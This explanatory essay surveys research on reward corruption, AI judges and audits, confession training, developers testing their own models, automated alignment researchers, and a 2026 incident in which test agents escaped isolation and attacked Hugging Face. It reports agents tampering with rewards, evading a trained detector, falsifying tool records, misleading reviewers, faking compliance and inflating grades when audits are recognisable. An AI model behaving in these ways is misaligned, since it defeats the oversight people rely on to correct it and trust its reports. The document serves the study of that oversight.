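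The researchers had no established metric to compare with the evolved one, so they tested how much it helped to improve the agent. They first ran a procedure for improving skills using the correct answers, or the best available scoring guide where there were none. They then ran the same procedure using the evolved metric instead. Across programming, database queries and report writing, the evolved metric produced 88 to 110 per cent of the first run's improvement on held-out tasks.

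When the researchers removed the safeguards based on the reference items, the metric became a detector that measured nothing useful. Even with the safeguards, some gaming occurred. In report writing, an independent judge found that the agent's new skills exploited the scoring guide. After the researchers added one detector to repair the metric, another judge preferred the new reports to the original agent's in 77 per cent of pairs, excluding ties. Reports have no correct answers to check against, so the evidence of improvement there depends heavily on these judges.

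*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system that writes a new set of checks for each task. In one example, a weekly report claims a completion rate of 92 per cent when the source data give 78 per cent. A check that only looks for the report file would pass it. The system instead recalculates the rate and records the evidence for its verdict. Some of its checks test whether the work meets a requirement, and others grade the work's quality.

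Before using the checks, the system tries to find mistakes in them. It creates examples that should pass, examples with deliberate errors, and near misses. Language models label these examples without seeing the checks. Let G be the set of examples that the current checks judge correctly, F the new ones that they get wrong, and G′ the set that a revised version judges correctly. The system accepts the revision only if

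G ⊆ G′ and F ∩ G′ ≠ ∅

The revised checks must still get every old success right, correct at least one new failure, and reach a verdict on every example.

The checks then stay fixed while the agent uses them to revise its work and choose between versions, so a higher score cannot come from easier checks. The system can change the checks again only between rounds. The underlying model's parameters never change.

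Feng and colleagues compared the checks with the graders of two benchmarks, which the system never saw. When a grader ranked one piece of work above another, the checks did not reverse the order in 82.3 per cent of pairs on one benchmark and 80.5 per cent on the other. However, the system may have seen some of this work when it wrote the checks, so these figures do not show how well the checks would rank new work.

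The agent also became more reliable. The share of tasks it completed successfully in all three runs rose from 45.0 to 54.0 per cent on the first benchmark and from 78.4 to 83.7 per cent on the second. Average scores rose by 1.2 and 2.0 points out of 100, but only the second gain was statistically significant. The full procedure makes many more model calls than a single attempt, and Feng and colleagues did not compare it with other ways of using the same amount of computation.

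### A judge for the new metric

A developer needs some way to compare a revised metric with the old one, but that comparison is itself a metric and can also be wrong. *Reward Engine* tests its checks against labels written by language models, and Feng and colleagues did not measure the labels' accuracy. They then test the result against benchmark graders that also rely partly on model judges. If all these models share a misunderstanding, the tests may confirm each other's mistakes.

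A fixed set of correct verdicts can end this regress, but a small set is easy to match by chance. If each of ten reference items is either good or bad, a metric that labels them at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. If a system searches through 1,000 such metrics, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 62 per cent. Double Ratchet's search is not random, but it can still favour metrics that happen to fit the ten items. Testing on a separate set of items can reveal that a metric matched the first set by chance, as the full set of directories did for Wahi's judge. The separate set becomes less useful if developers repeatedly use it to choose between metrics, because they may then pick one that happens to fit that set too.

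The reference verdicts also have to be correct. In one of Wahi's systems, a software fault had labelled a contract compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, and the judge marked this as an error. The model that revised the agent's instructions then deleted the rules about tax, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job. *Reward Engine*'s rule for accepting revisions does not prevent this kind of mistake. Once its checks agree with a wrong label, the rule rejects any revision that would correct the checks.

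## Separating the judge from the judged

One wrong label misled Wahi's contract system because nothing else in the system recorded the same fact. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies the general form of this problem, in which an agent learns what is good only from a reward signal that may be wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

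In their model, each state s of the world has a true reward R*(s) between 0 and 1. The agent observes

R̂(s) = Cₛ(R*(s))

where Cₛ describes how the signal distorts rewards in that state. In the shower, it turns any true reward into 1. In a room where the sensor works, it changes nothing.

### Rewards that nothing else can confirm

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If the reward signal there is too high, the agent can't detect the error from what it observes in other states.

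Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 both in the shower and when it bakes cakes, but only one of the two signals is right. In one world cakes are worth 1 and the shower 0, and in the other the values are reversed. The robot's observations are identical in both worlds, so its behavior is too. At each step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so it can't do better in one world without doing worse in the other.

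Everitt and colleagues show that if any distortion is possible, every world has such a mirror image. They measure performance by regret, the difference between the true reward the best strategy for that world would collect and what the agent collects. Their "no free lunch" theorem states that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Over 100 steps in the example, a robot that always chooses wrongly has a regret of 100, and one that tosses a coin at each step has an expected regret of 50, which is the lowest that any method of learning can guarantee.

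Limiting the number of faulty states does not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues also considered an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. They constructed worlds with n states of uncertain reliability, only two of which may be faulty. In these worlds, the agent's average regret per step still approaches 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 out of a possible 1 when n is ten. Its regret is high because it has no evidence about which signals are wrong, even though it reasons correctly.

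Learning becomes possible again if the agent can also observe a state's reward from other states. In an example with three states, A, B and C, only A is good, and the reward signal is faulty when the agent is in C. The agent knows that the signal is faulty in at most one state, but not which one.

| The agent is in | Observed reward of A | Observed reward of B | Observed reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
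| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C (faulty) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary agent observes each state's reward only from within that state: 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. All three signals could be right, or any one of them could be wrong, so A and C look equally good. An agent that observes each state's reward from all three states has nine observations. It can take the majority for each state, which gives the correct rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

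Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known to be reliable or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of faulty states. At most q of these observations are wrong, so the correct ones form a majority. For example, the agent needs observations from three states if one may be faulty and from five if two may be. A reliable state might be the laboratory where the designers built the robot. Reports about other states could come from an expert's behaviour, from stories about good and bad conduct, or from a person who occasionally carefully evaluates a situation.

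The theorem covers errors that depend on the agent's state when it receives the report. These include the errors of a system that can raise its own grade. They also include leniency, since a model that reviews its work in a fresh conversation is in effect reporting from another state. The theorem does not cover a mistake that every observer shares. For example, if all the reviewers of the invoice program read dates with the month first, a majority vote will confirm the misread date.

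### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

An agent that can tamper with every source of feedback has no reliable state to return to. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes training such an agent by separating the action it takes from the action the supervisor scores.

At each step, the agent draws two actions from its policy π, independently of each other. It carries out the first, a. It sends the second, k, to the supervisor as a question: how good would this action be here? The supervisor's approval δ(s, k) takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent doesn't need to add up later rewards. The agent sees a possibly corrupted score d̃ and adjusts its parameters θ by

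θ ← θ + η d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)

Here η is the step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to move θ to make k more likely. The higher the score, the more the update raises the probability of k.

Suppose the agent can either work, with an approval of 1, or tamper, with an approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent sees. The agent currently works half the time and tampers half the time.

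| Action that receives the score | Average score if it is the action taken | Average score if the agent draws it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

In the ordinary arrangement, tampering scores 9 points more than work. With separate draws, the extra 10 points are equally likely to go to a question about work or one about tampering, so work keeps its true lead of 1 point no matter how often the agent tampers.

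The general proof takes one line. Write the score as δ(s, k) + c, where the corruption c depends on a but not on k. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the average effect of c on the update is

E[c ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0

The last factor is zero because probabilities add up to 1, so adding a constant to every score does not change the average update. It can still make individual updates noisier.

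Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
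| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval. An agent trained on approval gains nothing by setting up later opportunities to tamper, so it threw the blocks only when it met them on its way to the apples. Separate draws then reduced tampering from 18 per cent to the rate of an agent that had no reason to tamper and presumably bumped into the blocks by accident. In a version based on a different learning algorithm, tampering fell from 26 to 12 per cent.

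Uesato and colleagues computed the approval scores with a network trained on the true rewards instead of collecting them from people, so the experiment assumes a supervisor who judges well. A human supervisor would also have to evaluate actions without ever seeing their results, which is harder than judging what the agent did.

The other main assumption is that tampering raises all scores equally. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise the score only for questions about the same action. A coding agent that deletes a test might leave a note persuading the reviewer that deleting tests is good practice. Suppose that in the example, tampering adds 10 points only to questions about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability x, tampering scores 10x on average and work scores 1, so training increases tampering if x is above 0.1 and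 reduces it if x is below 0.1. The method could therefore work for an agent that rarely tampers but fail for one that already tampers often.

Decoupling removes only the direct reward for a false grade. The models that Africa and Ting trained remained overconfident about their summaries even when their grades had no effect on reward. Africa and Ting also warn that decoupling may not be enough for a more capable model, which may inflate its grades if it recognises that they affect whether people trust it, whether people deploy it and which data people use to train it next. Their experiment did not test this.

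### How different a different model is

Using another model as the judge removes the most obvious connection between the judge and the work. It removes shared errors only to the extent that different models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

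Choosing a judge from another company helps only slightly. In a regression that also accounted for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm and 6.6 points more often on Hugging Face. A shared architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face; Helm had no architecture data. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74 per cent of their joint errors. Models from different companies may also be less independent than they appear. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

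In an invented example, a judge solves each problem itself and accepts answers that match its own. Of 100 questions, the producer gets 30 wrong and the judge gets 10 wrong, including 8 that the producer also missed. If their answers match 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, the judge accepts about 5 of the producer's 30 errors. If they matched only a third of the time, it would accept about 3. A judge that is no better than the producer and fails on 24 of the same questions would accept about 14 of the 30 at the same 60 per cent. The judge's ability therefore matters at least as much as its independence.

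Kim and colleagues found the corresponding bias when they used the best model from each company or architecture as a judge. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company or architecture, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for how accurate two models are. Two excellent models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

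κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly, their chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 80 per cent of the time, κ is about 0.42. Independent models have a κ of 0, and identical, fully confident models have a κ of 1. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how close the models came to agreeing when they chose different answers.

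Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because models similar to a good judge are often good themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and all were statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71 per cent correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67 per cent correct, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama scored 51 per cent.

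Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers and found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. They had no way to make a model less similar without changing its abilities, so they did not establish that similarity causes the higher scores. Both studies measure shared errors with multiple-choice questions, and their models date from early 2025 or before. Shared errors may be more or less common in long pieces of code.

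Adding judges helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but voting doesn't reveal which one. Training against a panel can make matters worse. Zhou's producer learned to write errors that judges from three model families accepted.

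Using a different model as the judge is a better remedy for leniency because the judge is no longer grading its own work, though it may still favour work that resembles its own. The change removes only some of the errors that the producer and judge share. Neither model gains from a false grade if the verdict doesn't affect its reward, but a producer rewarded for each approval can still gain by finding the new judge's weaknesses.

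Wahi's system divides authority among four components. One diagnoses failures, another drafts a change, a third reviews the draft, and a fourth runs the tests and applies approved changes. A change goes in only if it passes mechanical checks and the reviewer approves it, and it stays only if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall. No component can both propose and approve a change, which limits leniency and self-interested approval. But every component runs on one family of models, so they can share a misunderstanding. The drafting component also keeps the reviewer's objections for up to three attempts, so it may learn to pass review without fixing the fault.

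### A separate reward for admitting a fault

The system that produced the work often has the best evidence about its own shortcuts, because it took them. A company that penalises admissions gives the system a reason to hide its shortcuts, and so loses this evidence. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this by giving a model two separate rewards.

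The model first answers the user as usual, and training rewards the answer for correctness, style, safety and other qualities. A further message then asks the model for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores how complete and accurate the confession is.

The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer. Suppose a model earns 1 for an answer that cheats a test. If it admits this and the judge finds the admission accurate, it earns the full confession reward and keeps the 1. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) compares the arrangement to an anonymous tip line. Unlike a caller to a real tip line, the model can earn a reward for reporting itself and keep what it gained by cheating.

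Rewarding confessions could give a model a new reason to cheat if confessing a fault earned more than truthfully reporting none. OpenAI's design guards against this by applying the confession reward only to the confession, so a later admission does not reinforce the faulty answer. Kumar and colleagues similarly did not credit a model's first attempt with the bonus for improving on it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the number 12 or 18 after each sentence to make it look as though it had complied, then confessed that the counts were wrong. On average across the tests, the model broke an instruction without confessing it 4.4 per cent of the time.

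That rate appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. For instance, if a model broke instructions in 20 per cent of its responses, a rate of 4.4 per cent would mean it failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not notice its mistake. Confessions address gain because the model no longer loses by admitting a fault. They can't reveal an error that the model still makes when it writes the confession, such as the misread date. OpenAI doesn't report whether confessions also reduce leniency.

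Another model judges the confession, and it may be fooled as well. Suppose an accepted report earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If the judge spots a false denial with probability p and wrongly rejects a true admission with probability e, denial earns 1 − p on average and admission earns 1 − e. The confessing model gains by admitting the fault only if p is greater than e. This condition is easy to meet for a false word count, because the judge can check the admission by counting the words. It may not hold for a subtle flaw in a long program. If the judge would find the flaw 1 per cent of the time but misunderstand and reject a true admission 5 per cent of the time, denial earns 0.99 and admission 0.95. The model could also confess something minor and leave out the serious fault.

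OpenAI tested a version of this objection by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which scored higher while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account with evidence is generally easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge. The experiment supports this for cheating that the model can readily describe, but it was small by OpenAI's standards and does not settle what would happen with faults that the judge cannot understand. Barak and colleagues only hypothesize that such training leads to maximally honest confessions.

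Other researchers, including a group at Anthropic, have used variants of the same idea to train models to report their own deceptive behaviour. In all such training, developers can test honesty only on misbehaviour they can identify. They can plant opportunities to cheat whose details they know in advance, and check the model's reports against those details. But a model that reliably confesses to cheating in these tests may behave differently outside them.

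### How often to audit

A principal can also check a random sample of the grades against the truth. The condition for IBM's audited models, where an undetected false claim earned 1, extends to any gain g. If detection forfeits g and costs the system a further L, and audits cover a share q of the grades, inflation earns on average

(1 − q)g − qL

Honest grading earns 0 on the same scale, so it is the better strategy when

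q > g/(g + L)

With g = 0.3 and L = 2, the principal has to audit more than 0.3/2.3 of the grades, or about 13 per cent.

In theory, a larger penalty can replace frequent audits. With a penalty of L = 30, auditing 1 per cent of grades is just enough. But a system in training learns from the rewards it actually receives, and in 100 grades there is a 37 per cent chance of no audit. The principal must also be able to impose the penalty, as with liability in a repair contract.

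Audits that miss some inflation have to be more frequent. If an audit detects an inflated grade with probability d, the condition becomes qd > g/(g + L). When d is 0.5, the required rate doubles to 26 per cent. When d is below 0.13, even auditing every grade is not enough. False alarms raise the required rate further, because they also penalise honest grades.

The detection rate can also fall once a system trains against the detector. Uesato and colleagues built a tampering detector for their apple-collecting agents. It caught all the tampering by an agent that had never encountered it. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for apparent tampering and ended any episode in which the detector was more than 50 per cent sure. This agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered without being stopped in 46 per cent of episodes. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes overall,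 so the detector failed to stop more than half of the episodes with tampering. Checking every episode did not help, partly because the gain from tampering was so large. Tampering had raised the ordinary agent's observed returns to roughly 300 times the normal level, and a very large g pushes the threshold g/(g + L) towards 1.

Uesato and colleagues instead suggest leaving the detector out of the reward and using it only to decide whether to deploy the finished agent. Training then puts no direct pressure on the agent to evade the detector. The principal learns that something is wrong but still has to find another way to fix it.

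Audits also fail if the system can tell when one is coming. Suppose it recognises a share v of audits in advance, grades honestly in those cases and inflates the rest. The chance that one of the remaining grades faces an audit is then

q(1 − v)/(1 − qv)

If the principal audits 20 per cent of grades and the system recognises half of the audits, the chance of an audit when the system recognises none is 0.1/0.9, or about 11 per cent. This is below the 13 per cent threshold, so the system again benefits from inflating its grades, even though the overall audit rate is well above the threshold. The principal would have to audit 23 per cent of grades to deter inflation, and if the system recognises every audit, no rate below 100 per cent is enough. Africa and Ting note that the most advanced models are getting better at recognising evaluations. The safest audits therefore select ordinary work at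 random after the system has submitted its grade.

Wahi's "canary cases" are an easier way to check for one kind of cheating. No honest agent can pass these test cases, for instance because the stored answer is deliberately wrong, so an agent that passes one has probably copied the answer. Canaries would not catch an agent that inflates its grades without reading stored answers, and an agent that recognises a canary could fail it on purpose.

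Random audits mainly reduce what a system can gain from a false grade. If the auditor has the true answers, the audits also estimate how often grades are wrong for any reason. With 100 audits and a true error rate of 10 per cent, that estimate would typically be off by about 3 percentage points. The true answers can then be used in training, where a small share of them kept a self-graded model accurate. An auditor that shares the system's errors will approve them however often it checks. Auditing grades also does not stop a system from breaking things to repair them. Preventing that requires a different reward, such as one for the time things spend working.

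## AI developers that evaluate and repair their own systems

The company that develops an AI model usually also tests it for dangerous behaviour, corrects the faults it finds and decides when to release it. It then publishes the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies the release. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers reward hacking and weapons knowledge, among many other topics. Outside parties performed only a few of its evaluations.

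Developers have good reasons to test their own models. They have the model's parameters, its training records and its unreleased versions. Their staff know how they built the model, and they can change the training and repeat a test the same week. An outside evaluator who arrives shortly before release first has to learn how the model was built, and can't repair it.

But testing and repairing in quick succession can make the final result less informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist objects that Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many versions of Claude 4 during training, used the results to guide the training, and apparently stopped once the model passed enough of them. The system card doesn't state a stopping rule, so this last point is nostalgebraist's inference. If it is right, the released model was bound to pass most of its tests.

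Suppose every version of a model has the same fault and a test misses it 10 per cent of the time. If the developer tests up to ten versions and releases the first that passes, the chance that it releases a faulty one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, assuming the misses are independent. Training between tests may remove the fault. To find out whether it did, the developer needs a test that played no part in the training.

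### Claude as a tester of Claude

Developers also use their models to build and run the tests. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating it, under time pressure. In the card, Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) could use such work to influence how its capabilities are measured. A model that merely misunderstood the task could also affect the measurement.

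*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* makes a related criticism of how a later model was evaluated. The evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it does not claim that the model is unsafe.

Competitors can test each other's models instead. In 2025 Anthropic examined OpenAI's models with an auditing agent based on Claude, which held thousands of simulated conversations with them. Anthropic's staff read Claude's summaries and reviewed some of the material themselves. They had some concern about misuse and flattery in every model except OpenAI's o3. A competitor has no commercial reason to be lenient, but it may have one to be harsh. Claude's blind spots also affect the audit, whichever company's model is being tested.

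### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults out of small, openly available models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, flattery, reward hacking and making up facts.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods and the results so far, proposed a method, and described it in a short paper. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result to all five agents. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the training method.

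Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 0.75 of the gap to 1.0. The evaluator combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n results and takes the nth root. If a method closes 0.75, 0.75 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0.38. A method scores zero if it fails to improve on any one of the benchmarks, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest ones.

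The evaluator also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check could miss small losses, because it rejected a method only when the confidence interval for the new score lay entirely below the original model's. It could not detect damage to other abilities.

The best methods closed 26 per cent (for flattery) to 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on another benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues used this hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested their choice with Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen method did better than no training for almost every fault and conversation length. This is the cleanest evidence that the repairs worked,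 because nobody had selected methods by their Petri scores.

An outsider can check much of this. The code, the benchmarks and the models under repair are public, and each short paper was final before its author saw any result. Repeating a whole search would also be affordable. At the quoted rate of about $4 per agent per hour, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the processors.

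### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and learned from each result. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat.

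Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and random error gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high. The human ideas had far fewer chances to score high by luck.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a starker contrast, with automated researchers closing 85 per cent of the deception gap and human researchers closing 20 per cent. The paper's chart of the main run gives 82 per cent for the agents. Its summary chart compares the average of the agents' best ideas with the average human idea, which favours the agents more than comparing the best ideas from each group would.

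Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs from one human idea, and these runs performed about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same human research beforehand, so the result concerns only who sets the direction. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reported that agents outperformed people, in this case at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

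### Who checked the automated researchers

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code before training, and reviewed suspected cases of cheating afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some cases involved more than one of these.

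None of these methods became a reported result, but the 2.4 per cent rate includes only the cheating that Claude recognised in its own work. The true rate could be higher if the researcher and reviewer share a blind spot or the reviewer is lenient. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation.

The public benchmarks limit the harm, because a bad method has to improve a score that Claude does not set. Some of these scores are not fully independent, because language models grade the answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers research for which no such benchmark exists. It warns that agents' mistakes in this research would be concentrated among the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and that agents with the same parameters and training data may make similar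 mistakes. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research.

The last experiment comes closest to a developer repairing its own product. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the measured gap, while the version that Anthropic released closed 72 per cent.

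This result is harder to trust than the main one. Petri was the independent test for the small models, but here it supplied the score that Sonnet was trying to raise. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment, because Anthropic does not publish the parameters of its Claude models.

### Measuring how much research AI leads

Anthropic also uses Claude to measure Claude's share of the company's research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

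If the rating model wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, a true share of 18 per cent would appear as about 26 per cent. But the same error would have produced a figure of at least 10 per cent in February, so a constant bias of this size cannot explain the rise. A bias that grew over the period could explain part of it, for example if people and agents began to work together in ways that made it harder to tell who was leading. People could test for this by rating a random sample from both months without seeing Claude's verdicts.

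AI can speed up research without leading it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the company's code. This gives a developer a practical reason to have a model do the review too.

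### Two reports on the same incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated and also brought in two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI's report and the outside investigators' report both came out on 26 August, giving readers a rare chance to compare a developer's account of a failure with an outside one.

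*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the outside investigation. The table compares them with the terms of OpenAI's own investigation.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Its own choice | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI, for dates OpenAI set |
| Period covered | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, almost all of it from 7 July |
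| Evidence | Training runs, infrastructure, security alerts, transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, conversations with nine researchers |
| Access to the main model | Stopped using it on 25 July | None |
| Payment | Its own budget | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Control over the text | Full | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

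OpenAI staff traced the behaviour to its origins by reviewing old training runs. They found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it and received a positive reward.

OpenAI also disclosed warnings it had missed. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Wijk and colleagues could not have learned any of this from the transcripts they had. A developer's report on itself can therefore contain damaging facts that outsiders would not have found.

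The outside investigators focused on what the agents did and why. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI initially selected only about 285 transcripts for them to review. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which were also in the first set. The investigators say the new material led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

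To test whether the second set was complete, they also drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor who relies on a company for its records can use this kind of cross-check to detect missing ones, provided the company did not also filter the list used for the comparison.

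### Where the reports differ

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Many agents already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution. If Wijk and colleagues are right, a repair that protects the answers better would not remove an agent's reason to attack the scorer.

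The reports also seem to conflict over whether agents falsified records. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their set, in which an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. All of these falsifications were small and obvious tests. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use different records from the transcripts OpenAI handed over, but neither report establishes whether they do.

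OpenAI's most reassuring claims are about its safeguards. In preliminary experiments, it found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also reported that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The agreement with METR and Redwood excluded safeguards, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings, but it had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers.

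The outside investigation also had a problem with shared errors, because it relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators needed AI to read millions of words in six days, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent submitted malicious code under a misleading description, the analysis did not make the deception clear. A follow-up review by another analysis agent suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too concerning. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that the model lied to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

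The investigators also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this pressure influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice given the team more access than it first agreed to.

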